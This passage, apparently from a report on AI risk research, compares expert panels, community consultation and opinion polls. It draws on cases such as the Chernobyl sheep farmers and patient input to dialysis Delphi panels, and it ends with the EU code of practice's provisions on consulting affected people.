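| Programmers losing their skills (current, low risk) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Loss of minority languages (future, low risk) | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

The advantage of human research was 0.33 points smaller for future risks. A plausible reason is that researchers can interview people whom biased software has turned down for a job, but can't interview anyone who has experienced extinction. The choice of methods may also have contributed. For extinction, one technical option was to study a model's inner workings "to ensure" that people fully understand its decisions, which would clearly be useful if it succeeded. The survey included only two future risks, so it is hard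 to tell whether participants were responding to how distant the risk was or to the methods offered.

Technical researchers gave human research a significantly smaller advantage than sociotechnical researchers did. Governance researchers also gave it a smaller advantage, by 0.24 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). With 25 governance researchers, the result doesn't settle whether they undervalue human research.

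Bo and colleagues define human research to include both Delphi studies and community consultations, and their survey did not ask participants to choose between the two. The methods it listed for skill loss included consulting education experts, and those for extinction included interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems. Participants' enthusiasm for human research therefore does not show whether they wanted to question experts or affected people. The survey came closest to this comparison when it asked about studies of representative samples and of particular communities, and participants showed no significant preference for either.

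Lack of time and money may be another reason for relying on experts. When respondents rated obstacles to human studies from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of access to participants 1.8. Doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust averaged only 1.2. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another could not run a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI after losing a grant. A governance researcher thought that fieldwork with partner organizations might take ten times as long, even for a smaller study.

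These costs could push researchers toward expert panels even if they don't prefer them. Experts' addresses are often public, and many experts will answer a questionnaire without pay, as Bo and colleagues' participants did. Content moderators and dialysis patients are harder to find and have less professional reason to help. But it is easier to blame a lack of time than to admit thinking little of a method, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people most skeptical of human research may not have taken part.

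Reviews of published papers can show which methods researchers use, but not why. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Nearly 94 percent of the 2,182 safety papers relied on automated measurements. Human studies appeared in 1.1 percent of the safety papers and 10.5 percent of the 4,226 ethics papers. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro classed most research on discrimination and other harm to people as ethics. Only 94 of the ethics papers, about 2 percent, were mainly about participatory or community-centered design.

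Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 safety papers found by November 2023. The largest group developed and tested algorithms, and the next largest simulated AI agents. None of their method categories was for research with affected people. But they excluded papers about a single application that offered no broader lessons, which could easily rule out a study of how nurses cope with one hospital's software.

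*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field, either safety or ethics. The study did not count methods, but its finding means that a safety researcher who wants to consult patients may have no regular co-author who has done so. The two fields are less separate than that figure suggests, though, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

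None of these counts shows a preference for expert panels, because researchers testing an algorithm usually consult neither experts nor affected people. The counts also barely cover governance. Silva and Oduro found only 21 safety papers whose main subject was policy or governance, since most such work appears elsewhere. The evidence supports the narrower claim that technical safety researchers rarely study people and value such research somewhat less than their sociotechnical colleagues do. To test the claim about governance researchers, someone could count how often they question experts and how often they question affected people in their studies. A better test would be to give researchers the same question and budget and ask which method they would choose.

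### The case for expert panels

Researchers may have good reasons to choose a panel. The usual argument is that questions about AI risk are technical and specialists know more about them than other people do, that nobody can yet identify the people future systems will harm, and that panels are quick.

Many of the questions require value judgments as well as technical knowledge, and specialists have no special standing on value judgments. To put different kinds of harm on one scale, Saeri and colleagues had to ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their scale equates permanent authoritarian rule with a million deaths, but they acknowledge that the figure might belong closer to 100 million.

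Such judgments can reverse a ranking. Suppose a panel gives AI fraud a 20 percent chance of costing $100 billion and an AI-designed virus a 2 percent chance of killing a million people. Both outcomes count as catastrophic on the MIT scale, so fraud appears ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Using the same probabilities, someone who considers a million deaths fifty times as bad as losing $100 billion would multiply the 2 percent by fifty and conclude that the virus matters five times as much as fraud.

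Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction between two disagreements on their panel. They consider the disagreement about who is vulnerable largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle settle it. They call the disagreement about responsibility "largely normative". For example, more data will not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for the harm its customers' AI agents do, because that depends on how directly someone must contribute to a harm to be at fault. This objection limits the authority of expert panels to the part of a question that evidence could answer.

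Specialists know more about their specialty, but advice often depends on other things too. The sociologist Brian Wynne showed this in his study of Cumbrian sheep farmers who dealt with government scientists after Chernobyl. Rain had brought radioactive caesium down on the hills, and in June 1986 the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. It expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but the last ones in Britain ended in 2012. Its scientists had relied on the behavior of caesium in clay soils, which bind it and keep plants from absorbing it. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, caesium stays available to the grass, and so to the sheep.

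The scientists also made mistakes the farmers could have prevented. Some officials suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers knew hill sheep would not eat. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would reduce the caesium in the sheep grazing there. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hillsides would lose condition behind fences, which would spoil the results. The scientists eventually abandoned the experiment.

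Wynne's case supports using local knowledge and scientific expertise together. Consulting the farmers would not have corrected the three-week forecast, because they did not know how caesium behaves in peat and the correction required better soil science. But the farmers knew what hill sheep eat, which the scientists could not have learned from soil science.

AI researchers have made comparable mistakes. Silva and Oduro list several studies in which filters for toxic language, or the training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. A developer who checks a filter only against a standard set of labeled sentences may never notice the harm, because the people who labeled the sentences may have mistaken dialect for abuse.

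For some risks, future victims are hard to identify. Nobody can say today who would lose a job to an AI system that does not exist, which may be why some experts in the 2023 survey were unsure about warning affected people. But if experts can name the most vulnerable groups and sectors, researchers can look there for people to consult. If the danger is an attack on a hospital, nurses and patients are the obvious candidates, even if nobody knows which of them would be harmed. A nurse who has worked through an ordinary computer failure knows how long a ward can run on paper, and that knowledge applies equally if an AI agent causes the next failure. Extinction would affect everyone, so the harder problem there is finding anything that affected people know and specialists don't.

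Expert panels are often quicker than community consultation, but the difference depends on which panel and which consultation are compared. SaferAI's panel on ransomware took eight weeks. The MIT panel finished in November 2025, but its results did not come out until June 2026. A few group interviews with nurses could fit into that time. Speed alone cannot justify choosing human experts over communities, because a simulated panel can answer in 11 minutes. Speed matters most when a regulator has to act within days. A regulator could prepare for that by keeping a standing group of nurses and patients, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with forecasters.

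### The case for consultation

The argument for consulting affected people is that they know things specialists do not, and that people who bear a risk should have a say in how others manage it.

There is good evidence for the claim about knowledge, including from AI research. For *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability and discussed its answers. The participants rarely found the answers openly offensive, but they were troubled by subtler stereotypes familiar from their own lives, such as disabled people existing to inspire others or needing an able-bodied person to rescue them. Many blamed the model's training text and recommended adding material by and about a wider range of disabled people.

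A filter that looks for insults would have passed most of those answers, so the participants identified a kind of harm that the usual tests miss. But they were judging a chatbot they could use, so the study is much weaker evidence that consultation would help with risks nobody has experienced. It also did not measure how common the stereotypes are.

Small samples are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. Suppose a new security rule would make care impossible for one nurse in ten. A researcher who interviews 20 nurses chosen at random has an 88 percent chance of meeting at least one nurse with this problem (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if 10 of the 20 oppose the rule, the share of all nurses who oppose it could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said of qualitative research that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if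 the researcher asks the right questions. Expert panels are often just as small. For example, five people supplied SaferAI's pilot estimates for the hardest puzzles.

Unrepresentative groups are a more serious problem, because a larger sample does not make up for missing the people who are hardest to reach. The *Guide for inclusive community consultations* (2022), written for health services, warns that the usual surveys, focus groups and interviews tend to exclude some communities. Health services design these consultations themselves, and their staff usually run them on the premises. A hospital that asks patients in its waiting room about an AI booking system will not hear from people who gave up trying to book. The guide recommends going out to the wider community instead, which is slower and more expensive.

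Affected people often lack technical knowledge. Few patients could estimate how much an AI agent raises the odds of a successful cyberattack, and their guesses would add little but noise. But they can say whether they would accept longer waits in exchange for a safer network, if someone first explains how much longer the waits would be and how much safer the network would become. Whoever writes that explanation has a lot of influence over the answer, much as the organizers of a Delphi study do when they summarize the panel's reasons. One precaution is to have specialists with differing views brief the group and answer its questions.

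The claim that people who bear a risk should have a say in it is moral, so evidence cannot prove it, but its limits are fairly clear. Affected people do not all want the same thing. A dialysis patient may want the hospital to spend whatever it takes on backups, while a patient waiting for a new hip may want it to spend the money on surgeons. Each has a conflict of interest, just as an employee of an AI company does. People with a stake have a strong claim to be heard, but this does not show that any one group of them should decide.

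Consultation can also be a sham. Bo and colleagues coined the term "human-washing" for research that includes people only to look valid, and the European panel that wanted more citizen participation also worried about tokenism. A company could ask patients about an AI system after signing the contract for it, then advertise that it had consulted them. If no decisions are still open, it would be more honest not to consult. Otherwise, organizers can guard against sham consultation by stating beforehand which decisions are open and publishing afterward what they changed and why they rejected other suggestions.

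### Why an opinion poll is not enough

Pollsters ask the public about AI far more often than researchers consult affected communities. Polls are a poor substitute for consultation because pollsters select people to resemble the population, not for their stake or experience. For example, about 30,000 people in Britain depend on dialysis, so a random poll of 2,000 British adults would include roughly one of them, whose answer would barely affect the average.

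Respondents to a poll also have to choose among answers that somebody else wrote. A nurse can tick "somewhat concerned" about AI in hospitals but cannot explain that the new system logs staff out during an emergency. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI, with a median of 607 participants. In 38 of them, the researchers reported no feedback from participants on the survey's design. Fourteen papers claimed representative samples, though they used the word "representative" inconsistently.

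A sample that represents a country well can still misrepresent a minority within it. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys described as nationally representative. The smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1 percent in one survey and 6 percent in another, while the figures for the white majority showed no such discrepancy.

The terms are not entirely settled. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put attitude surveys on the fourth rung, "consultation", which she considered a form of tokenism if used alone, because nothing obliges the people in power to act on what they hear. Community consultation in the fuller sense lets people raise matters that the organizers had not thought of, and it can rank higher on the ladder if participants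 also share in the decision.

Polls are still the right tool for finding out how widespread an opinion is and whether experts share it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
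|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The two groups disagreed sharply about the benefits of AI but hardly at all about regulating it. A government that asked either group whether it supported stricter rules would have got much the same answer.

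The public may be gloomier partly because it knows less. But these experts knew about AI rather than labor markets, and their own careers were benefiting from AI. They also disagreed among themselves, with 63 percent of the men but only 36 percent of the women expecting AI to be good for the country. The poll cannot show who is right about jobs. A consultation could add information the poll doesn't capture, such as what a call-center worker knows about how a company is already using AI to replace staff.

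### Patients on Delphi panels

Health researchers use Delphi panels that include both affected people and specialists to choose core outcome sets. A core outcome set is a short list of results that every trial of treatments for a condition should measure. Without one, a trial might report blood tests when patients care more about whether they can work. Patients and clinicians typically rate the importance of each possible outcome from 1 to 9.

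Evangelidis and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a Set of Core Outcomes for Trials in Hemodialysis*, recruited 1,181 people from 73 countries for a three-round Delphi. Fewer than a fifth were patients or their caregivers, and the rest were health professionals. Their average ratings differed on several outcomes:

| Outcome | Rated higher by | Difference in average rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
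| Death | Professionals | 1.0 |
| Admission to hospital | Professionals | 1.0 |
| Ability to travel | Patients and caregivers | 0.9 |
| Time free of dialysis | Patients and caregivers | 0.5 |

A panel of doctors would have given less weight to whether patients can visit their families, and a panel of patients would have given less weight to survival. Neither group was mistaken about the facts. Patients who spend several days a week attached to a machine have reason to care about how they live as well as how long. But both groups gave high priority to fatigue, heart disease and death.

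Patients sometimes add an outcome that specialists had overlooked. When patients joined an international conference on rheumatology trials in 2002, they said that fatigue was among the worst effects of rheumatoid arthritis, though trials seldom measured it. Within a few years, the conference recommended measuring fatigue in all trials of the disease.

A panel that includes both experts and affected people can still overlook what the affected people consider important if the researchers pool everyone's answers. Suppose a panel has 80 clinicians and 20 patients, and keeps any outcome that 70 percent of the panel consider critical. If 40 clinicians and 18 patients consider the ability to travel critical, the panel drops it with 58 percent support, even though 90 percent of the patients consider it critical. A rule that keeps any outcome that 70 percent of either group consider critical would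 retain it. But this rule produces a longer list, and somebody still has to decide which outcomes to cut.

The feedback participants receive also affects how much groups agree. Brookes and colleagues (2016) ran randomized trials inside three Delphi studies of patients and health professionals. Some participants saw only their own group's ratings, while others saw both groups' ratings separately. Patients and professionals agreed on whether to keep 65 to 82 percent of the items, depending on the study, when they had seen only their own group's ratings, and 74 to 94 percent when they had seen both. The groups may have learned from one another, or patients may have deferred to professionals. Researchers can check by reporting how far each group moved.

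A regulator could adapt this design to attacks on hospitals. Nurses and patients would first describe how an attack and each precaution would affect care. Security specialists would estimate the likelihood of an attack and how much each precaution would reduce it. Both groups would then rate the precautions over several rounds, with feedback from each other. The regulator would publish the two groups' answers separately. If specialists favored a strict log-in rule and nurses opposed it because it delays treatment, the regulator would know about the problem before the rule took effect.

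The same approach could improve the MIT severity scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on which harms are equally severe. Comparing deaths with lost votes is a value judgment, so members of the public have as good a claim to a place on that panel as AI specialists. Specialists could then use the scale to estimate probabilities, a task where their knowledge is relevant.

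This design would be harder to apply to AI than to dialysis, because dialysis patients share a condition they have lived with, while a general-purpose AI model affects almost everyone, in very different ways. Combining expert and community judgment is therefore most promising for a specific use of AI, such as a hospital's booking system or a company's hiring software.

### What the EU's code asks of developers

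European law has begun to provide for both methods, though it does not require either. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. It covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

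Companies that sign the code must gather background information about each major risk, and the code lists eight example methods. One is expert interviews or panels. Another is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods", which can be used, for example, to study a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. The code does not rank the methods, and because the list ends in "and/or", a company could rely on web searches and literature reviews without consulting anyone. But the breadth and depth of the information must be appropriate to the risk, so the EU's AI Office might have grounds to object if a company assessed a danger to patients without speaking to any patients.

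The code is similarly flexible about consulting affected people after a model's release. Companies must monitor the model, and "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" is one of 11 examples of how to do it. The rules on outside testers are much firmer. With some exceptions, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models.

Companies have done little consulting on their own initiative. Silva and Oduro observe that developers have designed their safety frameworks internally rather than through community consultation, and that most frameworks contain no trigger for action if a model discriminates. They name two exceptions, the frameworks of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere.

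The code could make token consultation easier to detect because it requires a company's framework to describe whether input from outsiders influences its decisions to develop or release a model and, if so, by what process. A company may answer that it has no such process. But if it advertises that it consulted patients, the AI Office can compare that claim with the framework and ask whether anything the patients said could have stopped the release.
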